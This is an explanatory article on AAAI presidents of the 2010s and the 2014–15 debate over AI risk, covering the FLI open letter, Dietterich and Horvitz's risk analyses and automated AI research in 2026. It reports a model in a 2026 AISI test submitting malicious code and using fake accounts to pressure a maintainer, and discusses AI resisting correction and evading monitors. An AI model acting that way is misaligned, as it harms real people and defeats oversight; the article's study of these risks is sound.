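# AAAI presidents of the 2010s and the alarm about AI risk in 2014–15

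## Who led AAAI in the 2010s, and what alarm did they face in 2014–15?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is the main scientific society for AI research. It runs conferences, publishes the quarterly *AI Magazine* and names distinguished researchers as fellows. In 2014 and 2015 several famous people, few of whom worked in AI, warned that the technology could threaten humanity, and reporters asked AI researchers to respond. Henry Kautz, Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich and Subbarao Kambhampati, four of the computer scientists who led the society in the 2010s, took some part in the argument that followed. What they signed and wrote expressed their personal views, not official AAAI positions.

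The president leads the society, gives an address to its members and can commission studies, but has no say over what anyone researches. According to AAAI's list of past officers, presidents since 1985 have served two years, after two as president-elect and before two as past president. Kautz (2010–12) works on data science and knowledge representation, which is roughly the problem of putting facts about the world into a form that a program can reason with. Veloso (2012–14) is a roboticist. Dietterich (2014–16) is one of the founders of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Kambhampati (2016–18) works on automated planning, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

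Martha Pollack (2009–10) and Yolanda Gil (2018–20) also served as president during the decade. Three of the four held office in the society when the alarm began, Dietterich as president, Veloso as past president and Kambhampati as president-elect.

### The warnings

The first warning was a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the summer of 2014. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. Bostrom was already known for his work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He connected the two subjects by arguing that if people build a superintelligence whose goals differ from their own, they may get no chance to correct the mistake.

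Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at MIT that autumn and compared AI research to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) records both occasions. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) summarised Hawking's reason, which was that machines could redesign themselves faster than biological evolution could keep up. This is a version of what the statistician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still.

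Bill Gates came last, at the end of January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. He replied that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. By then, many AI researchers had signed an open letter alongside Musk and Hawking, and Dietterich's name was the second on it. Popular Science nevertheless reported the exchange under the title *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), and much of the coverage similarly divided people too neatly into worried celebrities and calm experts.

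### The society's earlier look at the question

AAAI had already considered some of these concerns. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, including Dietterich and Veloso, who both attended its meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Kautz and Kambhampati were not members. Dietterich also helped present the panel's work at the IJCAI conference that July.

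The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a computer system. The group that studied these fears suggested a campaign to tell outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were. Still, the panelists wanted more research on how to understand and check the range of things a complex system might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood. The report mentions a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" but doesn't explain it, and it gives no probabilities, so it is good evidence of what leading researchers felt in 2009 but gives little support for their view.

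### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Six years later the feeling had shifted, at least in part. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, invited researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Roughly 70 came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The organisers kept the press out so that people could talk freely.

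Selman, one of the speakers, gave an insider's account of the change in his slides. He wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that the 2009 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Since then, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would supply a description of the surroundings, but nothing did so reliably. Once programs could recognise what was in front of a camera, all that older work became usable. But he also wrote that researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching had not agreed on what to do about it.

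The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as speakers in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Dietterich sat on a panel about law and ethics the next morning. The caption of the group photograph names him but not the other three presidents.

The letter came out of this meeting. It was public by 11 January 2015, although the page that now carries it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015. On 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reprinted the full text in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and reported that over 70 people had signed. The Future of Life Institute announced the letter the same day in *AI Leaders Sign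 Open Letter*, by Galef (2015).

The letter is milder than the headlines about it suggest. It opens with a short history of recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and image classification. It then explains that once small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money, investment rises and leads to further progress. The signatories write that the possible benefits are huge, including the end of disease and poverty, and that researchers should therefore work on avoiding "potential pitfalls". They recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and cite the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", or call for a ban or a pause.

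The stronger material is in a longer document that went with the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It begins with near-term subjects such as jobs, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then sorts the engineering work by four questions an engineer would ask: Did I build the system right? Did I build the right system? Can I keep intruders from manipulating it? If I built it wrong, can I still fix it? A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates how a system can be built right and still be the wrong system. It is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the instruction should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

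They turn only after this to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Many of their readers thought such machines very remote, so they need an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Some AI researchers are trying to build such machines.
2. Few people could say with great confidence that the chance of success in the foreseeable future is negligible. Experts have a poor record with this kind of denial: in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
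3. A modest investment in safety does not need a high probability of success, only one that is not negligible. People insure their homes without expecting a fire.
4. So a modest amount of research on the safety of such machines is worth paying for now.

Rutherford is a slightly convenient example. AI's own history has at least as many forecasts that were too optimistic, and Horvitz and Selman had written in 2009 that AI scientists openly found progress disappointing against earlier hopes. This hardly weakens the argument, because its second step only needs forecasts to be unreliable, and errors in both directions show that they are. The insurance comparison is weaker. An insurer pays out after a fire, whereas research done in 2015 might be useless for machines built decades later on quite different principles. A sceptic could accept everything the argument says about probability and still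 doubt that the research would offer any protection. But the conclusion is very modest, which is presumably why so many people who disagreed about superintelligence were able to sign.

Reporters presented it differently. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, collected some of the headlines, including "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines". In response, Littman (2015) called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" in *Rise of the Machines*. Gizmodo gave an accurate article an alarming title, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, although the text said that the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm this kind of alarm, and that an AI takeover was "not that big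 of a worry for us".

Musk, who signed the same letter, thought existential risk from AI was a very big worry. A signature is therefore evidence that a person wanted more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but it doesn't show whether they believed in an existential risk.

### Who signed

*AI Magazine* printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is first, Dietterich is second, as "President of AAAI", and Horvitz is third. Kautz is further down, with only his university beside his name. This early list includes seven past, serving or future presidents of the society: Dietterich, Horvitz, Kautz, the former presidents Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, and Selman and Francesca Rossi,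 who both held the office later. It also includes the founders of DeepMind and three leading figures in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

Veloso and Kambhampati are not on the printed list of signatories, so neither was among the first to sign. Either could have signed later, since the editors printed only the first of the nearly 7,000 names collected by the time the magazine went to press, and the total has since passed 11,000. Their absence does not show that they refused.

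### What Kautz thought

Kautz left the least evidence of the four. The firmest is his signature on the letter, which commits him only to its moderate wording. He did not serve on the 2008–09 panel, and neither he nor Kambhampati appears among the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the booklet for the Puerto Rico meeting.

His own list of lectures, *Talks* (University of Virginia), includes nothing about AI risk from the years of the alarm. In 2014 he spoke on models of complex human activities. A 2016 talk has "alignment" in its title, but it concerns matching video to written descriptions, not the goals of AI systems. The first item with any bearing on the dangers of AI is "The Third AI Summer", his Engelmore Memorial Lecture at the AAAI conference in New York in February 2020. (Researchers call the field's periods of enthusiasm summers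 and its slumps winters.) The list has only 18 entries for 25 years, so it is obviously selective, and he may well have said more elsewhere. A lecture from 2020 is a poor guide to what he thought in January 2015, and it would be a mistake to credit him with a worked-out view on superintelligence, for or against.

### The money

Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which FLI would distribute. He cited the signatures as his reason, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". His own worry went well beyond the letter. In the video announcing the gift, he spoke of scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science quoted the video in an update to its article, and the magazine's writer conceded that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

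Nearly 300 teams applied. In the summer of 2015, the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winners and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. The $11 million in the title of its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, combined Musk's money with a contribution from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. FLI held back the other $4 million for whichever areas came to look most promising.

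The projects covered as wide a range of topics as the letter. The largest recommended grant was $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation long concerned with superintelligence, won support for work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. Other teams proposed to study liability law, the economic effects of AI or the mathematical verification of software. Two of the AAAI presidents also won grants, Dietterich for work on AI systems that meet situations their designers never anticipated, and Veloso for work on AI systems that explain their decisions to people.

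## What did Dietterich and Horvitz say about the risks of AI?

Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had set up AAAI's 2008–09 panel, responded to the alarm within weeks of the open letter. They published the first version of their response, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 26 January as a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. The second, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), came out in October as a Viewpoint, or opinion column, in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computing professionals.

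In January, Dietterich and Horvitz named three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows an instruction literally rather than as the person meant it. They also discussed how hard it is for a pilot to take over from an autopilot, but did not count this as a separate risk. They then wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". These passages are preserved in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)* (2015) on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been a topic.

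In the October version, Dietterich and Horvitz leave out the science-fiction sentence. They list handovers between people and machines as a fourth risk and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth as a fifth. They also ask for "deeper study" of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control". They don't mention the January post or explain the changes.

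However, the October version weakened one of the January warnings. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that people must not put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it will behave safely. In October, they set a firm condition of this kind only for cyberattacks, and otherwise urged computer scientists to work towards safe behaviour.

### Which risks come first

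In the October text, Dietterich and Horvitz write that even if computer scientists judge the risk of people losing control of machine intelligence "very small and far in the future", they "must continue to investigate" how it might happen. "More importantly", computer scientists should concentrate on the five near-term problems. In Communications of the ACM's video *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich called the short-term fears "definitely justified".

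One passage fits poorly with this ranking. Dietterich and Horvitz imagine an autonomous system with access to machines that synthesise biological molecules, to large parts of the financial markets, to major weapons or to online markets where it could hire people and computers to do tasks. They warn that without careful oversight and failsafes, such a system could be especially dangerous, and that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". If so, when people could lose control of a system depends partly on what they connect it to. People could make those connections long before anyone builds a superintelligence, so Dietterich and Horvitz had less reason than they suggest to put loss of control in the far future.

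### The five risks

**Bugs.** Software errors have already killed people and cost a great deal of money. Dietterich and Horvitz say AI should be held to the standard of the carefully tested software in autopilots and spacecraft. This is hard because engineers must find a way to guarantee the behaviour of a program that has learned from data, and the program must cope with situations nobody foresaw. Dietterich and Horvitz suggest a second process that watches the system, compares its actions with "the core intentions of the designer", and intervenes or raises an alarm if they diverge. But someone has to express those intentions in a form the monitor can use, and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem exists because people are bad at this.

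Dietterich and Horvitz said that AI programs are as vulnerable to cyberattacks as any other software, and that they also offer attackers new targets. An adversary could tamper with the training data, or with the preferences that determine how a system trades one outcome against another. They expected AI to help with defence too, by learning to recognise malicious software and by detecting abnormal behaviour in a system.

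Dietterich and Horvitz compare one risk to the tale of the **Sorcerer's Apprentice**, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In their modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and the car drives at 125 mph despite the danger to pedestrians and other drivers. In the January version of the example, the car drove at 300 mph and ran over pedestrians. They see many stories about runaway superintelligence as variations on this theme, because in all of them people have failed to instruct the machine correctly. They propose a system that works out what people intend and considers whether most people would call the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". It should also know when to stop and ask, and "always be open for feedback".

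**Shared control.** People and computers can do more together than either can alone. Dietterich and Horvitz give the example of Foldit, an online game whose players worked out the structure of a viral protein in three weeks. The danger comes when control has to pass quickly from one to the other. In a footnote, they cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985 before the crew regained control. A pilot who hasn't been following closely doesn't know what state the aircraft is in and may make a poor decision. AI could help by predicting when a person will need to take over and providing the necessary information in time.

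**Jobs and wealth.** Dietterich and Horvitz cite evidence that automation is partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and the median wage. In the video, Dietterich asked whether a very small group would control the systems and collect all the financial benefit. He and Horvitz want computer scientists to study the problem with economists and political scientists, and they look to economic policy to share the gains. They offer no technical fix. They write that current research was already addressing the other four risks, though not with enough effort.

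### The argument on LessWrong

The LessWrong post made two objections to the January version. Dietterich and Horvitz had said that machines taking instructions too literally was "not a new problem", but their solutions required machines with common sense and a reliable awareness of their own failures, both of which the critic thought "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art". The more important objection was that they had not engaged with the idea that "superintelligence makes the control problem qualitatively harder".

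The reasoning behind that complaint comes from Bostrom. Engineers normally learn from failure. If a car speeds, somebody stops it and the company corrects the software. This works only while the system can't prevent the correction. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent it, since a corrected machine would no longer pursue that goal, and it might also be able to. Requiring that a system "always be open for feedback" assumes that this problem has already been solved.

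A commenter, jsteinhardt, replied that the critic's excerpt was misleading. It had stopped mid-paragraph, right after the science-fiction sentence, and left out the statement that "we still have a great deal of work to do" on the risks of relying on AI. The critic added the missing passages and withdrew the post's original title, but maintained that the authors had said what the excerpt quoted.

Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz had both signed the open letter, and thought they were telling the public that the field had the matter under control. The critic replied, "They don't have it under control", and said that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence. The commenter explained that "under control" meant only that people were working on it, and mentioned an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended, where Nate Soares of the Machine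 Intelligence Research Institute had presented an open problem.

The complaint about the excerpt was fair, but the restored passages deal with bugs, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions, so they don't answer the objection about superintelligence. A participant in the thread suggested answering that the danger depends on a machine becoming extremely intelligent very fast, and that the speed is the most questionable part. Someone else noted that this argument wasn't in the January post. The Viewpoint comes closer, saying that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what is known about the limits of computation.

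### Can a machine's sense of what is reasonable keep it safe?

The critic's doubts about common sense have held up less well, since by 2026 language models could often judge, when asked, whether an action would be harmful. An incident that summer showed why this ability is not enough.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code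 to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

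The model may have misjudged the situation rather than ignored its own judgement, which would be a kinder reading for Dietterich and Horvitz's remedy. While working on the task, it often reasoned that its targets were only part of the simulation. But the researchers found its justifications invalid, and the model could reach the right answer when asked separately. On either reading, its ability to judge the action did not stop it from acting. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote as if a machine that understood what people consider reasonable would behave accordingly. Their proposal for a separate monitor holds up better because it doesn't rely on the system to restrain itself, although Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder too.

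Dietterich later stated the view behind the remedy more sharply. In an interview in Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, he said that the big risk is "that we build the wrong system". He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had not gone rogue and was "just doing what it had been programmed to do". This rightly puts the responsibility on the builders. It describes language models less well, because their behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and the developers may learn what they have built only by testing it.

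### Planning for what nobody anticipated

Dietterich's own research dealt with a different weakness, that AI systems can meet situations their designers did not anticipate. FLI recommended $200,000 for the work in 2015. He made it the subject of his presidential address to AAAI in February 2016, which *AI Magazine* printed as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). He argued that AI was not yet robust enough for its planned high-stakes uses, including self-driving cars, surgical robots and control of the power grid. He also favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

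The address distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A medical program may be unable to identify a patient's disease but still assign a probability to each disease on a list. These are known unknowns, while a disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown. Longer lists don't solve the problem, because nobody can write down everything that must be true for even a simple action to work. For a car to start, it must have fuel and a charged battery, and there must also be no potato in the tailpipe. A model that covered everything would also be so complex that training it would take an extremely large amount of data.

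Dietterich described eight ideas, four for each kind of ignorance. One idea for known unknowns is to maximize the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%, rather than the average of all outcomes. A conservation policy can have a good overall average and still let the species die out a quarter of the time. In his example, the more cautious approach raises the average of the worst outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up much of the possible gain.

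The cautious plan has a second advantage, which Chow and colleagues had proved in 2015. The plan that is best for the worst 10% of outcomes is also the plan that does best against an opponent who can change the probabilities in the planner's model. The opponent can multiply them by various factors, as long as the factors along any one course of events multiply to no more than ten. For the worst fraction α, the limit is 1/α. Caution therefore protects against wrong probabilities, but only for events the model includes. An event missing from the model has a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever the opponent multiplies it by.

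This is why the FLI project began with detecting unfamiliar objects. An image classifier usually has to assign every object to one of the categories it was trained on. Dietterich's group had trained one to recognise 54 groups of stream insects, and it would label a leaf or a twig as one of the 54. The group therefore gave each new object an anomaly score, which measures how little it resembles the training examples. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safe action, such as pulling a car over. The project's principle was that a system should first avoid unsafe outcomes "and only then maximize utility", where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is.

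Suppose a car's vision program can classify objects only as plastic bags or rocks, and it gives a 99% probability (an invented figure) that the shape ahead is a bag.

| Action | Utility | Chance of serious harm if the object is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 for a bag, −500 for a rock | 20% |
| Steer round slowly | 4 | 0.5% |
| Stop and call a person | 1 | 0.1% |

Driving on has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so a car that only maximises expected utility drives on. If the shape has an anomaly score of 0.9 and the alarm threshold is 0.6, the object may be neither a bag nor a rock, so the car can't rely on the 99%. If the safety rule allows only actions with less than a 1% chance of serious harm, the car can't drive on, and it steers round because 4 is better than 1.

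The 20% is the doubtful number, because there is no data on unanticipated objects and the designers have to guess how dangerous each action would be. No action is always safe, either. Dietterich told his interviewer that stopping is not always best, and on an icy road it can cause a collision.

### How well it worked

The early results mostly showed how hard the problem was. Training a standard classifier on more data made it more confident that objects from categories it had never seen belonged to the categories it knew. Kumar lists these among the project's findings as "terrible results".

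Anomaly scores did better, but they produced many false alarms. Dietterich reported a test in which the familiar objects were the letters A and B and the new ones were the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, the detector had to reject half of the familiar ones. If a car with this error rate met 1,000 objects, 10 of them new, it would catch nine or ten of the new ones but raise about 495 false alarms, more than any passenger would tolerate.

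In 2018 the team presented a method with a guarantee: with high probability, it would detect a chosen share of the new objects, such as 99%. The difficulty was to set the threshold without any labelled examples of the unknown. The method uses a large unlabelled sample of what the system will meet in practice, together with an estimate of how much of it is new. Here is how that can work, again with invented numbers. Take 10,000 objects from the road, of which 500 are new. The training data show that 40% of familiar objects score below a certain threshold, which makes 3,800 of the 9,500 familiar ones. If 3,805 objects in the whole sample score below it, about 5 of them must be new. That is 1% of 500, so the threshold catches the other 99%. (A real sample would have to be far larger, because chance variation would swamp a difference of five.)

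The guarantee covers missed objects but not false alarms, so in this example the car would still stop for 60% of the familiar things it met. The sample also has to represent the conditions in which the system will work, so the guarantee does not cover objects that first appear on the roads after the team collects its data. Eight years after his address, Dietterich gave a progress report on the problem, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), at that year's IJCAI conference.

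## Why did Dietterich think an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident?

Dietterich gave his fullest answer to the fear of runaway machines in a short essay for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. The question in 2015 was what they thought about machines that think. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) began with the nuclear metaphor in the term "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it makes people imagine "a kind of Smartonium", which blows up once researchers gather enough of it in one place. He thought that merely connecting AI programs to one another would never cause such an explosion, because it would require a very specific kind of system that people would have to build.

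### The four steps

The system would have to go round a loop:

1. It runs experiments on the world. Without them it could not get beyond what people already know. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but most sciences advance by collecting evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and engineers build prototypes.
2. It discovers simplifying structures, regularities that let a computer skip most of the work in a hard problem.
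3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that use those structures.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can run experiments of their own and produce even more powerful "offspring".

Dietterich judged the experiments and the design work feasible in 2015. Some "automated scientists" already existed, programs had designed algorithms several times, and he expected synthetic biology and 3D printing to help machines build hardware. He left open whether the simplifying structures would continue to be found. He knew of no system that had taken the last step of granting autonomy to its own creations.

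He called only that step dangerous. His reasoning seems to be that people still decide what to do with the results when a system just experiments and designs, but nobody has to once the designs can produce further designs. Most of these further designs would fail, as most new software does the first time, but with enough reproduction and variation he could not rule out an explosion.

This concession weakens the claim that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident. Dietterich gives good reasons to think that nobody will accidentally cause one by wiring programs together. But a company could build all four steps without anyone intending an explosion. It could automate its experiments and design work for ordinary commercial reasons, and later let the system allocate its own computers because approving each request is slow.

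### Why faster computers are not enough

Dietterich's doubts about the simplifying structures come from complexity theory, which studies how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, including finding the best strategy in a game and working out the structure of a molecule. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding them is slow. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. In 2015 nobody knew such a method, and most computer scientists believed that none exists.

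The crude way to solve a problem like this is to try every combination of choices. With n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n combinations. At a billion tries a second, 30 choices take about one second, 60 take about 37 years, and 90 take about 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Doubling the computing power allows one more choice in the same time, and a computer a million times as fast allows only 20 more.

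A machine that only builds faster versions of itself therefore gains very little on such problems. Finding structure that simplifies the problem helps far more. Suppose the machine discovers that the 60 choices fall into six groups of ten that don't affect one another. It can then solve each group separately, which takes 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 tries, or about six millionths of a second. An intelligence explosion would need discoveries like this repeatedly.

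Dietterich and Horvitz based their doubts about an explosion on the same idea in their Viewpoint in Communications of the ACM. But they admitted that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". Even without an explosion, such jumps could justify worries about losing control.

The writer Gwern Branwen collects the objections in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Proofs of NP-hardness concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst one. Real cases are often easier, and an answer close to the best will usually do. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. People have nevertheless solved a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest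 possible.

The limits apply to people too. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, and machines beat the best players at both.

These objections weaken the Viewpoint more than the essay. Branwen argues against the conclusion that AI can have only small consequences, which Dietterich never drew. In the essay, Dietterich said only that an explosion requires repeated discoveries, and he expected that more remained to be made.

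Complexity is a stronger argument about whether self-improvement keeps accelerating or levels off. Branwen quotes a version by Ramez Naam, a technology writer. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be quite right, because by the same rule the team could not have built the AI unless the team had more time than Naam gives the AI.

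Suppose instead that every generation gets as much time as the team had, and that the work it does is proportional to its intelligence. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the next three generations reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7. Later generations approach 4 but never pass it, so Naam is right that there is no runaway under these assumptions. But the ceiling depends on resources, and doubling the number of computers raises it to 8. Branwen objects that Naam holds resources fixed when a capable system might obtain more, and Dietterich wanted to control those resources.

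### Where Dietterich would intervene

One hope was that the supply of simplifying structures would run out, but Dietterich noted that few engineers or computer scientists would say their research had reached its limits. Another option was to regulate research on machines that design computing devices and algorithms. Almost no AI systems did such work at the time. Most were used to plan deliveries, control robots or recognise faces, and he saw no risk of a chain reaction in those. But people had proposed similar rules for synthetic biology and no one had adopted them. He thought such rules would be hard to enforce, and the research also promised "tremendous benefits".

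Dietterich therefore wanted to limit the resources that an automated designer could give to its designs. Some people had objected that a devious system could persuade its operators to give it more. He replied that this made for great science fiction, but that "in practice it is easy" to limit what a new system may use, since engineers do so every day when they test devices. He thought people should understand a system before they devote large resources to it, and should never grant autonomy to one they can't understand and control.

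Dietterich took the same view of who is in charge when Tom Ashbrook interviewed him for NPR's *On Point* on 16 July 2015 (*Managing The Artificial Intelligence Risk*). A caller argued that programmers should teach robots to love, and Dietterich answered that love is a relationship between people. According to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015), Ashbrook then began to ask what would happen if AI one day ran the world and did not recognise love, and Dietterich cut in, "We will not let AI run the world". This was a statement of intent. The essay explains why he thought people could carry it out, but not why they would all choose to.

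The same month, he told Etopia News, a blog, that press coverage of the FLI grants contained two misconceptions. One was that intelligence is a single quantity, "like temperature", and that machines will soon have more of it than people. AI systems were already better than people at complex calculations and at organising the contents of the web, and much worse at many other things. He expected them to overtake people in many more respects, though perhaps not in all, and he said that no system would suddenly "wake up". This is a fair correction, but a machine would not have to surpass people at everything to start an intelligence explosion, and surpassing them at AI research might be enough.

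The other misconception was that people would lose control of computers mainly because the computers became more capable. Dietterich said that anyone who has programmed a computer knows an ordinary bug can also cause a loss of control. The programmer can usually press control-C or reboot. But as engineers make computers more secure against attackers, they may also make them harder to stop when something goes wrong. This counts against his own claim that limiting a system's resources is easy.

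### The four steps in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using their systems for the design work that Dietterich had considered regulating. Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI companies have "for years" used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gave the company's own estimates of how far this had gone. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. People supervised it, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering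 on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Experiments are also easier to automate in AI research than Dietterich's example of the Large Hadron Collider suggests, because an AI experiment is often just a program that trains or tests another program.

It is harder to tell whether the discoveries will keep coming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

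Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging whether the simplifying structures are running out.

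METR's other November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. The results were uneven, as one would expect from Dietterich's remark about temperature. Models kept improving quickly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a new research direction requires this kind of judgement, so people still have an important role in AI research.

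Forecasters disagree about how long that will last. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough that a company would rather keep its AI systems that do research than have the best human researchers working without AI. Naam (2026) replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He extrapolated from models' benchmark scores to the length of task they should complete 80% of the time. The results were 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found.

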